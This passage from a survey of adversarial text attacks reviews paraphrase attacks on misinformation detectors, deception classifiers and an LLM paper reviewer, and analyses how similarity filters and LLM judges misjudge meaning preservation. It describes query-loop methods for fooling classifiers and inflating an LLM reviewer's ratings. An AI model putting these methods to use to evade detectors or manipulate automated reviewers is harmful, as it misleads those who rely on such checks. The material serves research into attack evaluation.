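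Those rates depend heavily on the automatic test. Zinkovich and colleagues judged 310 rewrites from several attacks themselves and found that only 67% of those the test accepted were valid. If the same share holds for SPARTA's successes, a rate of 42% falls to about 28%. The second objection to Zhao and colleagues' method therefore still applies, because the distance penalty encourages similar meanings but can't ensure them.

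### Rewriting loops with language models

A large language model can rewrite a text on request, with no template or special training. Its first rewrite may not fool the victim model, so the attacker repeats the process. In each round, the language model proposes several rewrites, the victim model scores them, and the attacker uses the scores to choose what to try next. The attack ends when the victim model's label changes or the attacker runs out of queries.

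The attacker can use the scores in two ways. They can give the language model its earlier attempts and their scores, so that it can imitate the better ones. They can also split the rewrites into small edits and have a separate search program combine them, so the language model doesn't need the scores.

### Misinformation detectors on a budget of 50 queries

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, cut the rewrites into edits. Their attack, TREPAT, splits a text into short fragments and asks a language model for several rewordings of each. It then compares every rewording with the original to extract the separate edits. For example, "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" became "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease", which gives three edits:

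- "rise of" → "surge in"
- "is resulting in" → "has caused"
- "discontent" → "unease"

TREPAT discards edits that only add or delete words, and edits that replace too much of the text. It then tries the rest, keeps the five most promising versions at each step and adds further edits to them. If it runs out of edits, it uses the language model to reword the best version so far. A simpler variant uses the language model's rewordings whole.

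Przybyła and colleagues tested the attack on four classifiers for each of four tasks: a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and two sizes of the language model Gemma. The attack had access to their confidence scores but was limited to 50 queries per text, because social media sites would probably block anyone who posted much more than that in a day. The reported rates correspond to between 400 and 416 texts per task. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's answer. BERT-Attack is the word-swapping attack from the previous section, and the next column shows results for a version that replaces words in random order instead of ranking them first.

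| Task (average length) | BERT-Attack | Random order | TREPAT, separate edits | TREPAT, whole rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 34.6% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking (41 words) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours (320 words) | 5.3% | 6.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news (709 words) | 0% | 11.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack fails completely on news because it runs out of queries before it finishes ranking the words. The random-order version avoids this and can outperform sentence rewriting. Against the smaller Gemma model, it changed the answer for 27.8% of the news articles, compared with 22.5% for TREPAT with whole rewordings and 15.0% for TREPAT with separate edits. But its rewrites were less similar to the originals by an automatic measure, scoring 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.9 for both versions of TREPAT.

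Whole rewordings usually succeed more often than separate edits, but they can differ much more from the original. In attacks on BERT using the propaganda texts, their average similarity to the original was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate edits.

Two linguists compared rewrites of 350 texts that both TREPAT and the best rival attack had rewritten successfully. They saw each original with both rewrites, without knowing which attack had produced which, and chose the rewrite that better preserved the meaning. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's rewrite in 64% of cases for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for news. When both made a choice, they agreed 75% of the time. The results for naturalness were closer, and on fact-checking they preferred the rival's rewrite in 60% of cases.

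This test compares two attacks, so a rewrite can win only because the other one is worse. One original text said that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-Attack changed this to six legs, and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!" TREPAT's version is clearly closer, but the test doesn't measure how many of TREPAT's rewrites keep the original meaning.

### Abstracts rewritten for a model reviewer

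In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) shows the language model that writes the paraphrases the scores they receive. The victim is another language model that reviews scientific papers and gives each an overall rating, so the attack aims to raise that rating instead of changing a class. The attack rewrites only the abstract, while the reviewer reads the whole paper.

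In each of 32 rounds, the attacking model writes eight new versions of the abstract. The attack discards any version that falls below a similarity threshold or reads too unnaturally according to a language model's probabilities. It has the reviewer rate each remaining version eight times, averages the ratings, and gives the versions and their scores to the attacking model as examples for the next round. This can take 2,048 queries per paper, about 40 times TREPAT's query budget.

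For each of five machine-learning and language-processing conferences, Kaneko collected 128 papers that the conference hadn't accepted. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Five models, including these three, were each used as the attacker.

On the ICLR conference's scale of 0 to 10, the average rating rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the attacker and whether the attacker had seen the whole paper. On NeurIPS's scale of 1 to 6, it rose from 2.3 to between 2.9 and 4.8. Abstracts tuned for one reviewer also raised ratings from the others, though by less.

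The attack is better compared with ordinary paraphrases, which scored 4.6 for ICLR and 2.5 for NeurIPS. Kaneko selected papers that the model reviewers had rated below half the maximum, and papers chosen for a low score tend to score somewhat higher when the same reviewer rates them again. Comparing the attack with ordinary paraphrasing removes most of this effect, and the gap is still large for the stronger attackers.

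Three doctoral students compared 64 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals. They gave 2 points for exactly the same meaning, 1 if some claims or details had changed, and 0 for a completely different meaning. Their average scores for the attack were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. Their averages for an attack without a meaning filter were between 0.5 and 0.7.

Kaneko concludes that the attack raises scores without changing the papers' claims, but the ratings don't support this for every abstract. An average of about 1.73 means the students found some difference in meaning in at least 13% of their judgements, and in about 27% if they never gave a 0. A reviewer might reasonably score an abstract differently if it makes a different claim. To protect the papers' authors, Kaneko published no excerpts, so readers can't check whether the differences made the work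 sound stronger.

### People and a language model rewriting lies and truths

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave people and a language model the same rewriting task. The target classifier was ModernBERT, a newer variant of BERT, trained to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones. It classified 78% of new stories correctly. The attackers rewrote stories from a pool of 262 that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence.

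Each attacker had up to ten attempts to make a true story look invented or an invented one look true, while preserving its meaning and staying within 20 words of its original length. After each attempt, they saw the classifier's answer and confidence. The study collected 330 series of attempts from paid online participants and 330 from Llama 3.3. Excluding series for inattention, shortening the story too much or preserving its meaning poorly left 223 from humans and 278 from the model.

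| Goal | Success, people | Success, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People did about equally well in both directions, but the language model succeeded almost only at making invented stories pass as true. In a control experiment, the researchers asked Llama for an ordinary paraphrase, without mentioning lies or a classifier, and 35.4% of the invented stories passed as true. When they stated the goal, its first attempts succeeded 53.8% of the time. Much of the model's success therefore comes from the way it writes, which this classifier associates with true stories. For true stories, neither request worked on the first attempt in more than 1% of cases.

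The meaning check compared the rewrites with three-sentence summaries of the originals, not with the originals themselves. A separate group of 349 people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically each text followed from the summary. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and human rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues kept all of Llama's rewrites but removed the 70 lowest-rated human ones, until there was no longer strong evidence of a difference from the originals.

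A three-sentence summary leaves out most of a story's details, so a rewrite can lose those details and still get a high rating. Llama's rewrites averaged slightly higher than the originals, perhaps only because they stayed close to the main events and were fluent. The check can catch a rewrite that tells a different story, but not one that changes when something happened or how the writer felt about it.

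### How fluent rewrites change content

Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply this definition to reworded questions, with a language model as the judge. A rewrite that drops or adds a detail isn't equivalent to the original, because the implication no longer holds in both directions.

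Templates can drop details they have no room for. In one example from Iyyer and colleagues, a speaker with dry lips asks for water and promises to try to tell the listener something. The template had room for two clauses, and the paraphrase, "give me some water, my lips are dry," reads well but leaves out the promise.

A dropped detail can also change the correct label. One of TREPAT's fact-checking texts paired the claim that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers with evidence that the 49ers selected him in the 2011 draft. The rewritten evidence states twice that Kaepernick "was selected by the 2011 nfl draft" and no longer names the team. The team connected the evidence to the claim, so the classifier's change of answer was reasonable. Przybyła and colleagues present the rewrite as an example of unnatural repetition.

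Language models also add content. Pfründer and colleagues print a story about taking a niece to breakfast, alongside Llama's version, which leaves out the 9 a.m. pick-up and the decision to forget about dieting, and adds a closing remark about "creating lasting memories". A participant's version keeps the time and the diet but presents the outing as one of their "usual days together", which turns a single event into a habit. It also weakens "adore" to "really fond of".

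Przybyła and colleagues found that language models often replaced crude or offensive wording with euphemisms that strayed too far from the original to be useful. TREPAT's limits on edit size removed most of these euphemisms. Such softening matters for attacks on content filters because the offensive wording may be the reason the text belongs in its class.

Even a short edit can change what a sentence is about. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules replaces the subject of a sentence with "it", so that "The dialog is atrocious" becomes "It is atrocious". In a film review, this turns a complaint about the dialogue into a complaint about the whole film. The sentiment stays negative, and at least 20 participants in the study accepted the rule as preserving meaning.

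Longer rewrites can hide a reversal of meaning. In an example from Zinkovich and colleagues, a language model asked to reword "the youngest person" produced a long description of the individual who would stand nearest the beginning if everyone in the picture lined up in order of birth. The researchers criticise this paraphrase as wordy and indirect, but it is also wrong, because the first person in such a line is the oldest. Language models asked to check the paraphrase accepted it as valid.

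## Automatic tests of whether meaning survived

An attack can try thousands of rewrites of a single text, so automatic filters do most of the checking for changes in meaning. The measured attack success rate will be too low if the filter rejects good paraphrases and too high if it accepts rewrites that change the meaning. Every widely used filter often accepts such rewrites.

### Comparing words

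Word cosine similarity compares a substitute with the word it replaces and ignores the rest of the sentence. With counter-fitted embeddings, it separates "good" from "bad" well, but it gives "poor" and "needy" the same score in a sentence about a family as in one about a film script. It also ignores grammar, so "vote" and "voted" count as close.

The Word Mover's Distance, which Lei and colleagues use, ignores word order, so the distance between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" is 0. It also becomes less sensitive to single-word changes as texts get longer, because each word in a text of n words carries 1/n of the weight. Replacing one word with another at distance d therefore adds at most d/n to the total.

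### Comparing whole texts

Most attacks that check whole sentences use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a text into a single embedding. They filter rewrites by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. BERTScore instead computes an embedding for each word in its context, matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities.

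Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, used the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to compare "This movie is so good" with two altered versions. The similarity score was 0.90 when "good" was changed to "bad" and 0.89 when it was changed to "tasty". They attribute the high score for "bad" to how such models are trained. USE was trained partly to predict neighbouring sentences, and BERT to predict hidden words, so both can place opposites close together, as ordinary word embeddings do.

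Long texts make the problem worse because each word has less influence on the total. Suppose a text's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If an attacker replaces k of the n words with unrelated ones, the two texts still share n − k vectors. The dot product of the sums is therefore n − k, and each sum has length √n, so

cos = (n − k) / (√n × √n) = 1 − k/n.

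Replacing one word in 20 leaves a similarity of 0.95, and replacing one in 100 leaves 0.99. With a threshold of 0.95, the attacker could replace any five words of a 100-word review, and changing just one may reverse its verdict. Replacing a word with its antonym keeps the similarity higher than using an unrelated word if the antonym's vector is close to the original word's. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, swapping one word in 20 for its antonym leaves a similarity of (19 + 0.5)/20 = 0.975.

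Real encoders take account of context and word order instead of just adding perpendicular vectors, and some words affect the result more than others, so a single "not" could lower the score by more than the formula predicts. In published examples, though, USE gave higher scores than the formula. The formula gives 0.80 for replacing one word in five, but USE gave the "so bad" example 0.90. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) includes an example that changes "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The formula gives 0.60 and USE gave 0.93.

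TextFooler and BAE limit this dilution by comparing only a 15-word window centred on the swapped word. By the formula, one unrelated word then gives a similarity of 0.933, however long the text is. But BAE compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can accumulate. If an attack compared whole 20-word texts this way, each of ten successive swaps could score 0.95, while the final text would score only 0.50 against the original.

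Automatic scores and human judgements of meaning differed widely in InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition in which teams attacked misinformation classifiers. The competition measured meaning automatically with BLEURT, a similarity score trained on human ratings. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), one team's report, states that people found the meaning preserved in only 11% of the team's rewrites. The texts averaged six sentences, so a rewrite could reverse the meaning of one sentence and leave most of the text intact, whereas the human checkers judged each text as a whole. Another entry, described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), fooled the classifiers effectively, but people judged that only 7% of its rewrites kept the original meaning. All the rewrites they checked came from the fact-checking task.

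### Probability and grammar

A language-model filter tests fluency, so it can accept a fluent sentence whose meaning has changed. Morris built an attack that replaces words with their antonyms and filtered the results with GPT-2, an early language model. The sentence about the standing women passed the filter, as did a film review in which "please those who love movies" had become "displease those who hate movies".

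Grammar checkers don't test meaning either, and they miss many grammatical errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per item. It found nothing wrong with a text that began "IBM to hires even more new workers".

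### Thresholds in well-known attacks

Chiang and Lee list the filters of eight attacks. In the table, A2T and CLARE are attacks from 2021. TextFooler-Adj is a stricter version of TextFooler whose thresholds Morris and colleagues derived from human ratings. Sentence similarity is the cosine similarity of USE embeddings unless the table names another encoder.

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text compared |
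|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | none | none | – |
| Genetic attack | embedding distance at most 0.5 | none | – |
| BERT-Attack | none | varies, at most 0.7 | whole text |
| CLARE | none | 0.7 | 15 words |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 15 words |
| A2T | 0.8 | 0.9 (DistilBERT) | 15 words |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | 15 words, against previous version |
| TextFooler-Adj | 0.9 | 0.98 | 15 words |

These differences matter because a 15-word window with one unrelated word scores 0.933 under the simple formula, which would pass TextFooler's sentence filter but narrowly fail BAE's. A threshold chosen for one encoder also can't be reused for another. BERTScore generally gives lower scores than USE, so the same threshold is stricter with BERTScore.

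Sources disagree about some of the thresholds. Hauser and colleagues give 0.2 for BERT-Attack, while Chiang and Lee say the value depends on the dataset. For TextFooler, Morris gives 0.5, and Hauser and colleagues give an official value of 0.841, which they convert to a cosine of 0.878. All three numbers probably describe the same limit, an angle of 0.5 radians between the two embeddings. The cosine of that angle is 0.878, 1 minus the angle is 0.5, and 1 minus the angle divided by π is 0.841. Someone who reads "0.5" as a cosine would set a far looser filter.

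### How many substitutes were real synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined attacks on a BERT model that sorts AG News items by topic. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word, and counted a replacement as valid only if WordNet lists it as a synonym for that sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, they would accept "commend" but reject "urge", which is a synonym for another sense of "recommend". They also rejected other forms of the same word, such as "recommendation", because these usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

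They looked at up to 30 candidates from each source for the words that TextFooler had replaced. They looked separately at the swaps in successful attacks. The first three rows of the table show their average counts per 30 candidates as percentages.

| Substitutes | Right-sense synonym | Wrong-sense synonym | Other form of the word | Antonym | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates: counter-fitted embeddings | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.2% | 0% | 90.7% |
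| Candidates: BERT, word hidden | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 96.4% |
| Candidates: BERT, word visible | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 93.3% |
| Used by PWWS (WordNet) | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Used by TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| Used by BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |
| Used by TextFooler-Adj | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 42.9% |

By this standard, more than 99% of the candidates from embeddings and from BERT were invalid, as were over 80% of the WordNet swaps. The paper's main text divides the same 26,600 PWWS swaps slightly differently, with 20.2% right-sense and 75.4% wrong-sense synonyms.

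The standard is too strict for the last column, which nobody checked by hand. For the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", BERT's candidates for "sets" included "announces", which would suit the headline well but isn't listed in WordNet as a synonym of "set". Most of the other candidates are worse. The embeddings' candidates for "private" included "soldier" and "camera".

Chiang and Lee don't count how many invalid substitutes each filter removed, but the table gives a rough idea. TextFooler takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, and the mix of words it used is almost identical to the mix of candidates. Its filters must have rejected some words, but they hardly raised the share of real synonyms. The comparison is inexact because TextFooler considers 50 candidates per word instead of 30, and its search also influences which words it uses.

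They also tested whether a threshold on word similarity can separate right-sense synonyms from other substitutes. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a random one in this test. Antonyms were easy to separate (0.980), as were random words (0.900 for common ones and 0.919 for rare ones). Wrong-sense synonyms were hard (0.627). The result for other forms of the same word was worse than chance (0.433), because their similarity scores are typically higher than those of right-sense synonyms.

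To test sentence-similarity scores, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each text, using one type of substitute at a time. The average USE score fell about as fast with antonyms as with right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms, and it stayed at roughly 0.80 or more even with random common words. Two newer and stronger general-purpose encoders did no better. Two encoders trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but the one A2T uses still didn't separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms very well.

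These results explain why TextFooler-Adj often replaces a word with another form of the same word instead of a synonym. These forms score highest on both word and sentence similarity, so raising the thresholds favours them, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. One TextFooler-Adj rewrite contains the phrase "turmoil in world oil marketed", which is ungrammatical but still clear. The stricter filters did remove many bad swaps, but those that remain often introduce grammatical errors.

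### Why a search finds the filter's mistakes

A filter that does well on ordinary sentence pairs can do badly in an attack, because the attack keeps only the rewrites that change the victim model's answer. Suppose an attack generates 1,000 rewrites, of which 500 keep the meaning and 500 change it. A filter that is right 95% of the time accepts 475 of the good rewrites and 25 of the bad ones. Among these accepted rewrites, the victim model wrongly changes its answer on 1% of the good ones (about 5) and changes its answer on 60% of the bad ones (15), where a different answer is often correct. The attack then has about 20 apparent successes, of which 15 are the filter's mistakes. This share grows as the victim model improves.

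Morris calls a rewrite that fools the filter a second-order adversarial example. The sentence about the two women is an example. When the victim model was tested on whether it followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". An attack with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would count that change as the model's error.

Morris also measured how much worse the filters do on pairs that resemble an attack's output. The score is the chance that a filter gives a real paraphrase a higher similarity than a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

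| Sentence pairs | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 0.827 | 0.764 |
| Pairs with the same words but often a different meaning (PAWS) | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| Sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in | 0.635 | 0.710 |

Morris ran the antonym attack directly against these filters, requiring at least three swaps, to see how easily a search can get past them. An ordinary synonym attack on a classifier, using the same filter and threshold, succeeded more than twice as often. Morris takes this as a sign that most successful attacks reveal real classifier errors. The comparison is weak evidence for that, since an ordinary attack can change the meaning with a single wrong-sense synonym rather than three antonyms. Which filter looks best also depends on the test. USE resisted the antonym attack better than BERTScore in all nine tests, although BERTScore had done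 better on the two harder sets of pairs.

Many attacks also search for rewrites that score well on the filter, so a high score is no longer independent evidence of quality. According to Hauser and colleagues, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all choose their last swap to maximise sentence similarity. LBA, the label-only attack by Guo and colleagues, guides its whole search with USE similarity, GPT-2's probabilities and LanguageTool's error count. With 100 queries per AG News item, its rewrites had an average USE similarity of 0.85 and only 0.74% more grammatical errors than the originals. Yet GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, rated only 15.5% of them fully understandable. The paper gives no such figure for the original news items, some of which may also be hard to follow.

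Herel and colleagues tried to fix the sentence filter by building an encoder from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "so good" and "so tasty" 0.95. An encoder trained this way learns the distinctions in its labels, such as praise versus blame, but it may miss a change that affects none of the labels, such as a different dish in a restaurant review.

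### Entailment in both directions

An entailment filter accepts a rewrite only if a classifier finds that each text implies the other. It can catch antonyms and dropped details, which similarity scores tend to miss. *D-Judge* (2026) compared such a filter with embedding similarity on 100 rewritten chatbot answers. People judged that 90.0% of the rewrites the filter accepted gave the same amount of usable information as the originals. The filter also had higher accuracy and recall than embedding similarity.

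But this filter is also a text classifier, of the kind that Chen and colleagues easily fooled. An attack that searches for text that passes an entailment filter will probably find the filter's mistakes too, so the 90% may not hold for such attacks.

### Asking a language model

One test is to ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing. On ordinary material, its answers can closely match people's. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) used a language model to judge whether a predicted edit request would lead to the same edit as the user's real request. The model agreed with a human checker on 93 of 100 pairs.

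Agreement was much lower when Zinkovich and colleagues tested two language models on 310 attack rewrites that they had labelled themselves. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which imply that 111 of the rewrites were valid. The detailed prompt in the table includes instructions and ten examples, and a rewrite passes only if the model scores it 5 out of 5. The extra filters reject rewrites that change capitals or final punctuation, or that have an embedding similarity below 0.825.

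| Judge | Valid rewrites accepted (of 111) | Invalid rewrites accepted (of 199) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, simple prompt | 107 | 116 | 61% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt | 105 | 93 | 68% |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt and extra filters | 94 | 46 | 80% |
| Llama Nemotron, simple prompt | 71 | 41 | 74% |
| Llama Nemotron, simple prompt and extra filters | 67 | 17 | 80% |

With the simple prompt, Qwen3 accepted more invalid rewrites than valid ones. Not all of these errors were about meaning, because Zinkovich and colleagues also counted a rewrite as invalid if it changed the capitalisation or final punctuation. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

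Zinkovich and colleagues chose the detailed Qwen3 prompt with extra filters because it best balanced accepting valid rewrites and rejecting invalid ones. The method in the last row may be better for estimating how often an attack really succeeds, because about 20% of the rewrites it accepts are invalid, compared with 33% for the chosen method. However, it also rejects 40% of the valid rewrites.

Language models that judge whether meaning survived accept riddle-like descriptions, such as the long one of "the youngest person" in the previous section, and can also reject good paraphrases. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a collection of tests with sentence pairs from ten domains, found an average error of 20.9% with the best prompt. In some cases, changing an active verb to a passive one was enough to make Llama 3 misjudge the pair with every prompt.

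Some studies ask a language model to classify the rewritten text, which checks whether the label was preserved rather than the meaning. GPT-4o gave 66.2% of LBA's rewritten film-review sentences their original label. Guo and colleagues' volunteers did so for a similar share, 70.4%, but they saw rewrites made with a larger query budget, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Using several language models as judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 language-model judges with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective questions, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with each other. Most of this gap disappeared on the one question with a verifiable answer. Combining the judges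 moved the scores closer to the models' consensus, not the human one.

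## What human readers say about the rewritten texts

Lei and colleagues tested their rewrites on five readers. Each reader saw 60 texts in shuffled order, half originals and half rewrites. The readers assigned each text to a class and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a human had written it. The class chosen by the majority counted as the readers' answer.

| Texts | Correct class, originals | Correct class, rewrites | Human-written, originals | Human-written, rewrites |
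|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 70% | 50% | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Spam | 80% | 80% | 3.23 | 3.10 |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 1.93 | 2.10 |

They conclude from these figures that the rewrites are "coherent and faithful to the original texts in the relevant respects". But they did not ask the readers whether a rewrite meant the same as its original, so the growth-hormone advertisement whose rewrite names the wrong hormone could pass both parts of the test.

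The test is also too small to show whether the rewrites kept their labels. If the 60 texts were divided evenly among three tasks and two versions, there were ten texts for each version of each task, which fits the reported percentages, all multiples of ten. Correct answers on news would then have fallen from seven to five. A gap of two or more would appear in nearly half of such tests even if the attack had no effect on readers. The perfect score on Yelp is also weak evidence, because readers would get all ten right about one time in 20 even if 26% of the rewritten reviews had changed class.

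Some of the scores for the original texts are also odd. Readers labelled only 70% of the unaltered news articles correctly, and guessing would give 50% because half the articles are fake. People often can't tell from the text alone whether a report is true, so asking them for the label is a poor way to check news rewrites. Readers thought the genuine Yelp reviews probably weren't written by humans, so the rewrites' similar scores mean little.

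### Labels reported as meaning

Other researchers have asked readers for a label and then described the answers as evidence about meaning. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) looked for film-review sentences in which swapping one word for a synonym changes a classifier's answer. Crowd workers labelled the sentiment of the sentences before and after the swap. Their labels stayed the same for 85% of sentences from the original test data and 71% of the sentences that the search had constructed. The paper's table gives these figures under the heading "Semantic Similarity".

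In one of the paper's printed examples, a reviewer compares a film to "a bad high school production of musicals", and the rewritten version replaces "bad" with "unhealthy". Both versions are negative, so workers who noticed the sentiment would judge them similar, although "unhealthy" doesn't mean the same thing as "bad" here.

In 2026, Guo and colleagues still judged meaning by labels, calling the rewrites that most often kept their label with GPT-4o the most "semantically preserved". Even by this lenient measure, the attack did some damage. Their film-review rewrites kept their label 66.2% of the time, while 91.5% of the originals were labelled correctly.

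### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers directly whether word substitutions preserve meaning. For 100 substitutions from each of four attacks on BERT, ten workers saw the two words and rated the claim that replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For another 100 substitutions per attack, five workers saw the old and new versions of an 11-word passage, one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. They rated the claim "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment." Answers ranged from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree"), with 5 meaning "Somewhat Agree".

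| Attack | Words alone: average | Words alone: rated 5 or more | In context: average | In context: rated 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

All the average ratings are below 4, the neutral score. Readers rate PWWS's substitutes much higher alone than in a sentence, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of them are synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. BAE has the lowest ratings, although its sentence-similarity filter is the strictest of the four attacks.

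These ratings are much worse than those in the papers that introduced the attacks. Hauser and colleagues think this is mainly because of how the earlier researchers showed the texts and what they asked. People asked whether two long documents are similar will tend to say yes without studying the details if only a few words differ. This explanation is plausible, but Hauser and colleagues didn't try both questions on the same texts.

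Hauser and colleagues also had to correct their own question. Their word-pair test included control pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", or "good" and "bad". In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, probably because they judged whether both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then added an example and a note explaining the difference, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the controls. Without the control pairs, they might have published ratings that were far too high.

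### From single substitutions to whole attacks

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every one of its substitutions is valid, meaning that its average rating is at least 5. They didn't ask anyone to rate a complete rewrite. Instead, they estimated the share of valid attacks from the share q of valid substitutions:

P(valid attack) ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

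where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. For TextFooler, q is 24%, so the chance that an attack is valid falls quickly with the number of changes:

| Words changed | Chance that all are valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.3% |

Weighting these chances by how many words the attacks actually changed gives about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these figures.

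The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is probably still too generous to the attacks. One of their reasons is that people are likely to judge a text with several changes more harshly than each change by itself. This seems right, because small shifts in meaning can add up, but they present it as an assumption, without data.

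Their other reason is that every attack except PWWS chooses its last substitution to keep the sentence as similar as possible to the original, so the last one tends to be milder than the rest. Uneven quality does lower the chance that all the substitutions are valid. If the chances for three substitutions are 16%, 16% and 40%, the average is still 24%, but all three are valid only 1.0% of the time instead of 1.4%. However, when an attack changes just one word, that word is the last substitution, so it should be valid more often than average. At least 2.6 percentage points of TextFooler's 4% must come from attacks with one or two changes, because attacks with three or more can add at most 1.4 points.

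The estimate may also be too low, for a reason Hauser and colleagues don't discuss. Valid substitutions may be concentrated in certain texts, because some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have few. If 48% of the substitutions are valid in half of the texts and none are valid in the other half, the average is still 24%, but the share of valid three-word attacks is half of 0.48³, or 5.5%, which is four times the original estimate. In the extreme case, where the substitutions in a text are either all valid or all invalid, the share would be 24%.

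The sample of 100 substitutions adds further uncertainty. A measured share of 24% is compatible with a true share of about 16% to 33%, which gives between 0.4% and 3.6% for three changes, so the figure of 96% is less precise than it looks. Most of these attacks still seem to fail the test, since about three quarters of the three-word attacks would fail even in the extreme case.

### Several questions about the same attacks

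Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 adults about the output of nine word-swapping attacks. The texts were film and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, and the rewrites had all succeeded against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants saw five rewrites and five unrelated originals, one at a time. For each they gave the sentiment, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
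2. They saw four more rewrites, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and picked that many words.
3. They saw the same four rewrites next to their originals and said whether the meaning was preserved: 1 for "No", 2 for "Somehow", 3 for "Almost" and 4 for "Yes".

In the table, FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack, and the swarm attack is the one by Zang and colleagues.

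| Attack | Correct sentiment | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov's greedy attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
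| All rewrites | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | not asked |

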